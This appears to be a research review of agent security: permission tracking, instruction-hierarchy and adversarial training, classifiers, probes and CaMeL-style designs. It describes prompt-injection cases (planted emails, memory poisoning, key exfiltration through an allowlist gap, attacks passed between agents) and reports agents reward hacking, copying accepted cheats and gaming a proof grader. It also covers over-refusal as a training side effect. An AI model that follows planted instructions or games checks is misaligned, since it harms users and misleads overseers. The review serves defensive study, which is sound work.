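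Permissions can also change while sub-agents are working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents mid-task, and warns that sub-agents can keep running after someone has shut down the parent agent. If the bookkeeper saw a suspicious payment and stopped the main agent, a sub-agent might still complete the payment.

### Principal contexts and mandatory access control

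To apply its rule, *Conflux* keeps a "principal context", a record of everyone who wrote anything the agent has read during the task. Before an action runs, software outside the model looks up each author in the organisation's existing access-control system and refuses the action if any author lacks permission or is unknown. An attacker's lack of permission is enough to block the action, so the software doesn't need to recognise a prompt injection.

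This works only if the record survives when an agent rewrites what it has read. In the paper's example, a trusted employee, Ava, copies an attacker's text into a new document. If the record names only Ava as the author, it omits the attacker, and the forbidden action becomes possible. A parent agent does something very similar whenever it turns a web page into a task for a sub-agent. To keep the guarantee across a handoff, the harness would have to attach a record of who wrote everything the parent had read, but harnesses now tend to lose this information.

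A parent can also influence its sub-agent by choosing which facts to leave out. The paper describes a gateway that influences a model in the same way, by passing on one honest message and withholding another that conflicts with it. This selection changes what the model will do even though the gateway writes nothing itself, and the proof no longer applies unless the record includes the selection.

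Conflux refuses delegation operations at runtime, and its proof covers only fixed permissions. The design describes how one principal could permit another to take a particular action for a limited time, without exceeding the grantor's own authority, but the researchers checked this only on small finite models. The proof allows many people to influence one action but does not model agents that delegate to each other or collude. The proof also excludes messages unless the organisation adds a separate permission for sending them, so it would not cover the email example as it stands.

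There is also no evidence yet of how much useful work the rule would block. The available runs on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of prompt injection attacks, involved only reading. The paper suggests planning the order of work so that less of it is blocked, for instance by sending a routine email before opening an untrusted page. Reordering can't help when the email has to contain something from the page.

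*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses mandatory access control, which restricts what programs may do through central rules they cannot change. Its system, SEAgent, graphs how information passes between users, agents, tools and databases as a task runs. Each agent, tool and database has labels, such as whether an agent comes from a verified source or how sensitive a tool is. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many trusted agents lie between them.

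Ji and colleagues describe a case in which a user installs a third-party browser agent, which then asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent has permission to open it, so a check on that agent alone would have passed. SEAgent refuses because it traces the request back to the browser agent.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent cut the success rate of ordinary prompt injection attacks from 39.14% to zero. The evidence for its multi-agent defence is much thinner and consists of the front-door case. The researchers also ran a multi-agent benchmark, but they enforced no policies in it and used it to measure overhead and task completion.

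The system allows any action that no rule matches, so it protects against a dangerous path only if someone anticipated it. Its labels do not change while it runs. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to, which leaves out the overeager agents in Anthropic's incident log.

The rules can also be too strict. In two harmless test tasks, SEAgent stopped an agent from entering health data or booking an appointment because the agent had just consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would allow both tasks, but it would also mean trusting anyone who can edit an article.

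### Cheating that spreads between agents

One agent can lead another to misbehave without passing on any permission. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid fixed the design and predictions before each experiment. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents in teams could also open a file of their teammates' earlier code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

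When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the file (34%) still cheated. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

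Vaid offers two explanations, and the results give some support to both. The label may work as permission. When lone agents had no cheat to copy but read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty file and no such sentence. The file also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why some copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

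To test larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater and no "accepted" labels. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% where honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

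Starting a new agent reduced the influence of a bad example. When the same conversation moved on to a second problem, with no teammates' code to read, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new instance can also remove the influence of an earlier refusal.

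The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, from 44% to 96%. These results are weak grounds for ranking developers, because Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The evidence is also limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

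The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a less controlled example, in which a swarm of 100 Google DeepMind agents worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found a gap in the grader that let it pass off a trivial statement as a difficult one. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

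Neither Conflux's permission rule nor SEAgent's path rules are designed to catch this, because every agent was allowed to read the shared work and submit its own. Vaid recommends that a system mark work in the shared record as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents have a way to get an acceptance reversed. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

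## The case for relying on the model

Vaid's experiments involved nothing for access rules to block, so the outcome depended largely on the model. People who favour model-centred safety think the same is true of much of agent security.

The serious case for relying on the model is that it must provide most of the protection, because no other component can determine what an action means. A payment to a new account may be fraud, or it may be for the printing supplier's bill after the supplier changed banks. The bank receives the same request in both cases. Hardly anyone argues that the model should be the only protection, and even Anthropic, which invests heavily in model-level safeguards, writes that the model layer "can't stand alone".

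*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* opposes relying on the model as the security boundary, but calls this the dominant viewpoint in the field. The position also has some support from practice. OpenAI reports that most attacks on ChatGPT try to make it send private information from a conversation to a third party, and that most of those it knows of fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. For the rest, a separate mechanism detects the transmission and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI's count would not include leaks that nobody noticed.

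### What outside rules leave to judgement

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's job changes with every request and often during the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that users state an agent's limits in fuzzy natural language, and treats translating those limits into enforceable rules as an open research problem.

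Limits enforced outside an agent can still depend partly on a model's judgement, as they do in Google's Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a list, kept for each task, of the websites the browser's agent may read or act on. Nobody can write that list in advance for every task a user might think of, so a model built on Gemini decides whether a new site is relevant to the request, and the browser enforces the decision.

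Tight limits also make agents less useful. When Claude runs code for a claude.ai user, it does so in a temporary container with no access to the user's own files. Anthropic says this keeps the blast radius minimal, "but so is the ceiling on what Claude can do". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* presents the company's browser agent as a way to reach internal dashboards, old systems and supplier portals that have no connector, using the logins the user already has. The bookkeeper's invoice portal is one such site. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that fixed controls alone may not balance security and utility as desired, and suggests adding classifiers. The trade-off is real, although the Forum's members sell these agents and so have an interest in keeping them useful.

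Another argument is that safeguards trained into a model are present wherever it is deployed, without being rebuilt for each product. By contrast, Anthropic had to design separate containment for claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, and the Codex sandbox covers only one tool. However, the behaviour that training produces can vary with the harness. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the same model overstepped far more often in one harness than in another.

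The case for relying on the model is perhaps clearest when an authorised user misuses the system. A customer who asks for help with a cyberattack has a valid account and passes every access check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) studies such requests because they closely resemble valuable defensive work and, to a lesser degree, ordinary programming.Oversight that separates harmful requests from legitimate ones therefore has to read what the user asks for.

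But the harm isn't always visible in the request. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the agent nearly always carried out the theft hidden in the employee's prompt. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done so too, and that only limits in the environment would have stopped the theft.

### Training on an instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) attributed prompt injection and jailbreaks largely to models giving a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. The remedy was to train models to prefer the higher-ranked source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₄ be the sets of responses that satisfy the system, developer, user and tool messages. Working down the ranks,

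Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids payments to accounts outside the approved list, and an email tells the agent to pay a new account. No response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the email. But if no higher-priority message mentions accounts, a response can satisfy them all, and the email's instruction stands. Under this definition, the hierarchy protects the firm only where someone has already stated a limit that the attack would break.

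Each training exercise contains a high-priority instruction, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, a blank for a conflicting lower-priority message, and a short Python program that checks the answer. An attacker model without safety guardrails fills the blank. It tries a message on the model in training, reads the result and revises the message, until it stops or uses up its budget. The model in training then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that pass the check more likely.

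Guo and colleagues used ordinary code to grade each training task pass or fail, because a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of an AI judge. They also kept the tasks easy, so that a failure would reflect the wrong choice of whom to obey and not a lack of skill. Grading by code limits the range of tasks, since no short program can decide whether a reply to a jailbreak is harmful. The researchers therefore rely on the training generalising, and to a fair extent it did. Average robustness in GPT-5 Mini rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, several of them unlike the training tasks.

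The usual side effect is over-refusal, where a model learns that refusing is safe and turns down harmless requests. The dataset includes exercises that penalise this. Leaving them out raised average robustness slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but lowered helpfulness on safety tests from 0.773 to 0.613. Even with them included, the model's win rate in chat comparisons against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The paper calls these slight regressions, while OpenAI's public summary lists the same figures under the heading "No capability regressions".

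Other researchers have varied this training method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how a user's prompt relates to higher-priority instructions before they answer, and reports attack success rates up to 20 percentage points lower. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations at the top as more severe. It too treats over-refusal as a side effect to minimize.

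### Training against automated attackers

Hierarchy exercises are short and artificial, while adversarial training uses attacks built for an agent's real work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that the company trained to find injections against its browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final attack.

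The attacker learns from whether the agent carried out the harmful task, which may take tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently succeed against it. OpenAI released the resulting model to every Atlas user.

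Anthropic rewards Claude during training for recognising and refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages. The company also keeps a growing library of successful attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use, and trains later models on it. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar process at Google, which catalogues each new attack, generates synthetic variants, and holds some of them back for testing.

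All this takes a lot of computing, and it never finishes, because each new kind of attack requires another round. Training can also use only attacks that have already been found. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed, and the company has an advantage over outsiders because it can read reasoning traces that it does not publish. But Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, so developers probably need both human and automated testing.

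### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Developers can train a classifier on examples that people or other models have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, or they can give a general-purpose model a written description of what to look for, without further training. An input classifier screens what the agent reads, and an output classifier judges the agent's reply or next action. In Claude in Chrome, for example, a classifier compares each proposed action with what the user asked for and blocks actions that don't match.

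Chrome's agent has an injection classifier that runs alongside the main model, and a separate critic that can veto actions. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but none of the raw web content, so text on an attacker's page cannot reach it directly. Parker acknowledges that this gives the critic less context, which complicates the argument that only the model understands what an action means. A reviewer that read the supplier's whole email could better judge a change of bank details, but the email could also mislead it.

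Every classifier adds delay and false alarms, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking all traffic with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the system. The benefit also depends on the main model. Guo and colleagues found that some add-on defences, such as having a second model rewrite the answer, helped the original GPT-5 Mini but slightly reduced its capability. After hierarchy training, similar defences helped little and reduced capability more, and some also made the model less robust. However, an output monitor still slowed an attacker model that kept learning, so a test with a fixed set of attacks can understate a monitor's value.

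### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Because the model computes them anyway, running the probe adds almost no computation.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each training prompt carried a label, harmful or harmless. For a prompt of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ from a middle layer, the simplest probe computes

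score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b.

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the score, converted to a value between 0 and 1, matches the labels as closely as possible. After training, a value above a chosen threshold triggers a safeguard.

Averaging token scores works badly on long prompts. If ten tokens each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.0005 in one of 100,000, a length an agent's prompt can easily reach. The researchers instead use the highest-scoring tokens, so that harmless text cannot dilute the signal. Training on long prompts would have been another option, but it would have raised training costs more than tenfold.

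Their best probes matched Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost. A combined system accepted the probe's verdict when the score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases, about 8%, to Gemini. The combined system had a lower error rate than either part alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar gain on Claude Sonnet 4 from combining a probe with separate classifiers, all set to refuse only 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. That probe learned from another classifier's graded scores, so it may also have learned some of that classifier's mistakes.

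Google now runs such probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Developers also have to retrain a probe for each new model, because it depends on the activations of the model it was trained on. A firm that uses a model through an API usually cannot add its own probes.

### What the companies concede

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes firm guarantees difficult. It has not withdrawn this assessment, and in March 2026 it added that defence cannot depend only on filtering inputs and that designers must limit the damage from successful attacks.

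Google's position has barely changed. Parker conceded in December 2025 that the model that plans the Chrome agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it reads untrusted pages. In April 2026, Gavish reported that training had made Gemini significantly better at ignoring planted instructions, but still maintained that prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

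Anthropic has gone furthest in relying on the model. In November 2025 it warned that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. By the general release of Claude in Chrome, it had retired its original test because no attack succeeded against its newest models, and on a harder test at most 0.3% of attacks got past the full set of safeguards. The Decoder covered similar results under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic did not go that far, and called prompt injection "a moving target". But it let the agent act in the browser without asking the user to approve each step, which is better evidence of its confidence than its wording.

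### How far the employee analogy goes

Companies already trust people with bank accounts and confidential files, even though those people sometimes fall for scams. OpenAI wants users to be able to trust its browser agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". By this argument, a firm that accepts some risk from a trained bookkeeper can accept a similar risk from a well-trained model.

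Much of OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams on people is sound. The bookkeeper and the agent both have to act on messages from strangers, both can recognise an odd request that no written rule covers, and nobody expects either to be infallible. The Decoder nevertheless calls the comparison misleading, and there are several reasons to be wary of it.

Thousands of firms may run the same model, so an attack that works on one copy is likely to work on many others, whereas a forged letter that fools one bookkeeper may well fail with the next. Uniformity does have one advantage for defenders: OpenAI could send a retrained model to all its Atlas users at once, far faster than any company could retrain every bookkeeper.

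Attackers can also retry easily. A person who receives ten suspicious emails in a morning grows wary and may warn colleagues, but an agent that starts each session afresh has no memory of the first nine. When Guo and colleagues paid people to attack the hierarchy-trained GPT-5 Mini, only 0.4% of attempts succeeded, but the testers made about 52 attempts per task and eventually succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks. A failure rate that would be excellent for an employee who faces a few scams a year can be poor for software that attackers can probe all day. An employee who diverts a payment also risks dismissal and prosecution, and nothing comparable deters a model.

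Companies don't rely on judgement alone either, even with people they trust. OpenAI's version of the analogy is a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker has rules to follow, but customers may lie or make threats. The company expects some of them to succeed, so it uses separate software to cap refunds and flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to place the same controls on an agent as on a person in that job. For the invoice agent, that would mean someone else has to approve any new supplier before the agent can pay it.

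## The case for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which fourteen researchers first posted in May 2026 and have since revised, argues that software outside the model should enforce every security guarantee for an agent. The model may propose any action, and that software decides whether the action happens. A cap on refunds works similarly, because it holds whether the employee issuing them is honest, careless or deceived. Some of the researchers had already taken this position in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), which called hardening a single model useful but often insufficient.

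Part of the argument comes from the history of image classifiers. For years, researchers proposed ways to make them resist doctored pictures, and other researchers kept breaking those defences. The paper describes the same pattern in language models, where attackers still succeed without much extra effort, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. This conjecture extrapolates from past failures, and a sufficiently robust model would refute it.

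The remaining problems would apply even to a much better model. Natural-language instructions can mean different things in different contexts, so if the model decides what the user has authorised, permission depends on an unwritten interpretation. The model may also act differently when it repeats a task. Removing the randomness would make it respond the same way to the same prompt, but an attacker could still look for a different prompt that works. Adding a second model as a guard helps less than it seems to, because attackers have got past both models by combining an input that fools the first with one that fools the second.

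### The threat model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the security boundary at the agent's "action boundary", which is all the interfaces through which the agent can reach or change something worth protecting, such as files, commands, network connections and saved state. An authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer sets the policy for these interfaces, and nothing the agent reads can expand what that policy allows.

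The goal is to prevent prohibited actions, whatever their cause, so a prohibited request that the monitor blocks is not a violation. An attacker could fool the invoice agent completely without breaching the firm's security if every harmful request failed. By this standard, how often attacks fool the model matters less than what the model can do once fooled.

The attacker in this threat model controls some of what the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output, but has no access to the model's internals and has not already broken into the trusted computing base. The model might be well behaved, or it might have a hidden backdoor or goals of its own.

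The model might also attack the software that confines it. An operating system's kernel has to handle any request from a hostile program safely, and the paper holds the agent's monitor to the same standard. A monitor that works only when the agent sends it sensible requests does not meet that standard.

Tools are generally outside the trusted computing base, except for any part that helps enforce a rule. For the invoice agent, the trusted parts would include the list of approved suppliers and the software that checks each payment against it, but not the bank's website or the supplier's email. If the agent can edit the list, as it could when the supplier changed banks, an untrusted component can rewrite the policy and the list no longer protects anything.

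### Five principles and where they come from

The paper builds its case on five principles, most of which are about fifty years old. James P. Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force described the reference monitor and required that it be tamper-proof, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a longer list of design principles in 1975.

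Under least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, each component gets only the permissions its task needs. An agent paying an invoice needs permission to read one supplier's email, but not to send email.

Complete mediation requires the monitor to check every request. A rule that covers the payment tool but not the browser would fail this requirement if the agent could pay through the bank's website.

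Tamper resistance protects the trusted computing base from the components it controls. An agent that can edit its own permission settings violates this principle.

Secure information flow covers what happens to data after someone has legitimately accessed it. The invoice agent may need to read the firm's bank balance, but that doesn't entitle it to put the balance in an email to a supplier. Dorothy Denning described the idea mathematically in 1976, using labels that travel with the data.

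The last principle, which the paper calls the human weak link, is that people can undermine the other four. A user may approve a request without understanding it, an administrator may write a policy that is too loose, and a developer may leave a bug in the monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder made a related point when they asked for protections that are easy to use correctly.

Norm Hardy's 1988 account of the confused deputy shows why checking access alone is not enough. A compiler had permission to write usage records in a protected directory. A user who lacked this permission told the compiler to save its output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file. The access check passed because the compiler was allowed to write there. A parent agent can misuse a sub-agent in the same way.

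### The eleven attacks

To show that these principles matter for agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Devin and Cursor, and identifies which principles the product violated in each case. Its summary lists secure information flow for all eleven attacks, least privilege for six, complete mediation for three, and tamper resistance and the human weak link for two each. These counts are approximate because the paper's descriptions of some attacks name principles that the summary omits.

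In one case, text planted in a document or website got into the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The memory should have held the user's own preferences, so letting an attacker's text into it violated tamper resistance. The app could also contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it.

In the other case, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read access keys and send them off the developer's machine. The harness required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its list of exceptions wrongly included one network utility, and that single entry was enough to defeat the check.

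This review shows that old principles describe new failures well, but not that applying them would have prevented the attacks, because it worked backwards from known failures and did not rebuild the products and attack them again. It also describes some of its suggested fixes as incomplete. For Copilot, nobody can list every safe web address, and the review calls the information-flow controls needed against one attack on a ChatGPT browsing agent an open problem.

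Secure information flow is also a very broad principle. Nearly any successful attack moves data or influence somewhere it should not go, so matching the principle to all eleven attacks gives little guidance on which control to build. The sample is narrow too, since ten of the eleven cases come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, one of the paper's authors. A stronger test would put the controls into a working agent, attack it, and count how many ordinary tasks it could still complete. Researchers have repeatedly tested a system called CaMeL this way.

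### How CaMeL works

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, which builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. One would plan and use tools without ever reading untrusted text, which would go to a second model that has no tools. Jing and colleagues count CaMeL among several recent designs that separate planning from acting and enforce that separation through the system's structure.

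Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that CaMeL's designers found in the two-model proposal. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, so an attacker who has edited them cannot add a step to the plan. But the attacker can make the reading model, which extracts the address, return a different one. The agent then follows the correct plan and sends the document to the wrong person. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example of a related leak, in which the reading model copies private notes into a reply and the plan sends the reply.

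CaMeL deals with this by adding a third component, an interpreter that is ordinary software. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how the parts work together. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model and stores the answer in a variable whose contents the planning model does not see.

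The interpreter also labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their labels.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks a CaMeL agent to pay this morning's invoice from the printing supplier. An attacker has sent an email that imitates the supplier's, with a false account number and a hidden instruction to forward the firm's mail. The firm's policy allows a payment only if the account number came from a trusted source or is on the approved list.

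| Step in the plan | What carries it out | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Find this morning's email from the printing supplier | Mail tool | The interpreter labels the email untrusted, because anyone can send one |
| Extract the amount and account number | Reading model | Both values inherit the untrusted label |
| Pay that amount to that account | Bank tool, if the policy allows | The interpreter blocks the call, because the account number is untrusted and not on the list |

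The hidden instruction fails at the second step. The reading model may try to follow it, but that model has no tools and can return only an amount and an account number, and no step in the plan forwards mail. The false account number gets further because it looks like a normal answer. The interpreter then blocks the payment or, depending on the policy, asks the bookkeeper to decide, and it can do either without recognising the email as an attack.

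A genuine invoice would carry the same untrusted labels, but its account number would be on the list and the payment would go through. An attacker could still inflate the amount, since this policy checks only the account. Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter rule:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point of every possible run". The rule allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount depends on untrusted data. It would stop the inflated invoice, but also every genuine one, because the amount always comes from an email. The firm would have to make an exception, which security engineers call an endorsement, for instance by accepting invoice amounts up to a certain limit.

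AgentDojo, the standard benchmark, includes a very similar task, in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file that also contains an attacker's instructions. *NOMOS* (2026) reports the result for another system that checks tool calls against written rules. The model followed the attacker's instructions and requested a payment to the attacker, but the check blocked it because the recipient was unknown. In another version, the model tried to send private data in the subject line of a zero-dollar payment. The check blocked that payment for the same reason, although it never examined the subject line.

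### How labels spread

Labels are useful only if they stay with the data when it changes form. The usual rule is that a new value receives a label at least as restrictive as the label of everything that went into it. *SPA* (2026), which applies information-flow control to agents that keep data between requests, writes the rule for a step s with inputs x₁ to xₙ as

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ).

Here λ(x) is the label of x, and ⊔ combines labels into the least restrictive label that satisfies them all. If one input is trusted and another is untrusted, the result is untrusted. If the whole firm can read one file but only its owners can read another, only those owners can read a summary of both.

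The term pc is the label of the conditions that led the program to this step. Suppose a plan pays an invoice today if the email's sender calls it urgent, and next week otherwise. The payment date contains no text from the email, but the sender chose it. Including pc makes the date untrusted as well.

The same rule applies to the reading model, so its answer keeps the labels of everything it read. Otherwise, an attacker could pass a false account number through the model and make it look trustworthy. The rule is cautious, because an answer that uses only one of the ten documents a model read still receives the labels of all ten. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that storing untrusted results in variables keeps these labels out of the planning model's context, where they would restrict every later action.

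Tracking is easy to get slightly wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. First, if a program changes a variable only when a secret condition holds, an unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL labels the variable only when it changes. Second, a refusal can reveal a little, and the ordinary software that lets CaMeL retry after a failure has no labels, so repeated attempts could reveal more.

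Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents to close such gaps. They proved that every program in it, including those a model writes during the task, satisfies noninterference. Roughly, this means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change how likely any trusted result is, though it may affect whether the program finishes. A proof checker verified the theorem, and the agent runs on the verified software. Nobody can currently prove anything comparable about a language model's resistance to prompt injection.

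### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original AgentDojo results as showing that nearly all prompt injection attacks were eliminated, with task performance comparable to an unprotected agent's. Later tests support the security result but show worse task performance than first reported.

In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the researchers' own system. They ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, which may have put it at some disadvantage. The number of tasks CaMeL completes also depends heavily on its policies. Garby and colleagues found that turning on its policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

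*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks even with policy enforcement switched off. This suggests that most of those attacks try to add an action, which a fixed plan already prevents. They are therefore a weak test of the labels, which are meant to catch a correct action with a false argument.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that revised its injections after seeing which ones worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall. If its policies are correct, rewording an injection does not help the attacker, because CaMeL's decisions do not depend on the wording. But on four of the five models, CaMeL reduced completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence did.

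*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) reports the most recent measurements. It divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tests each model against 949 attacks in three configurations: with no CaMeL, with a separate CaMeL system in each agent, and with an extended version, multi-CaMeL. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
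|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past the separate CaMeL systems all exploited a handoff between agents. In another demonstration, an attacker planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent retrieved the records, a second summarised them, and a third was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. The first two followed their plans, but the second included the summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

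Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Under mild assumptions, in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data alter an agent's plan, even if each agent is secure by itself. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving each handoff separate fields for instructions and data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its labels as it moves between agents.

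GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark shows no benefit from adding CaMeL to that model. The researchers warn that this doesn't establish general immunity, because the attacks were fixed and large tests with adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model they covered. Still, for the strongest models, the case for CaMeL rests more on its guarantee than on a measured reduction in successful attacks.

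The loss in task completion also seems to shrink as models improve. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest two. These tests used no data policies, which would probably have lowered completion rates further.

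### From tool calls to mouse clicks

The invoice example assumed that the bank offers a payment function that takes an amount and an account number. The bookkeeper's actual agent works in a browser and pays by clicking on parts of a page. The same click could pay a bill, delete a record or open an advertisement, depending on what is on the screen. The agent also has to see the screen before each click, which seems incompatible with a planner that is not allowed to look at untrusted content.

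Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, got around this by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. When the program runs, a second model looks at the screen, answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and finds the coordinates of buttons. The answers determine which branch of the program the interpreter follows. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

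The paper tests this on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the protected system completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's headline figure of 57% of the original performance uses the five-attempt result. A user would benefit from the extra attempts only with a reliable way to tell which one had worked.

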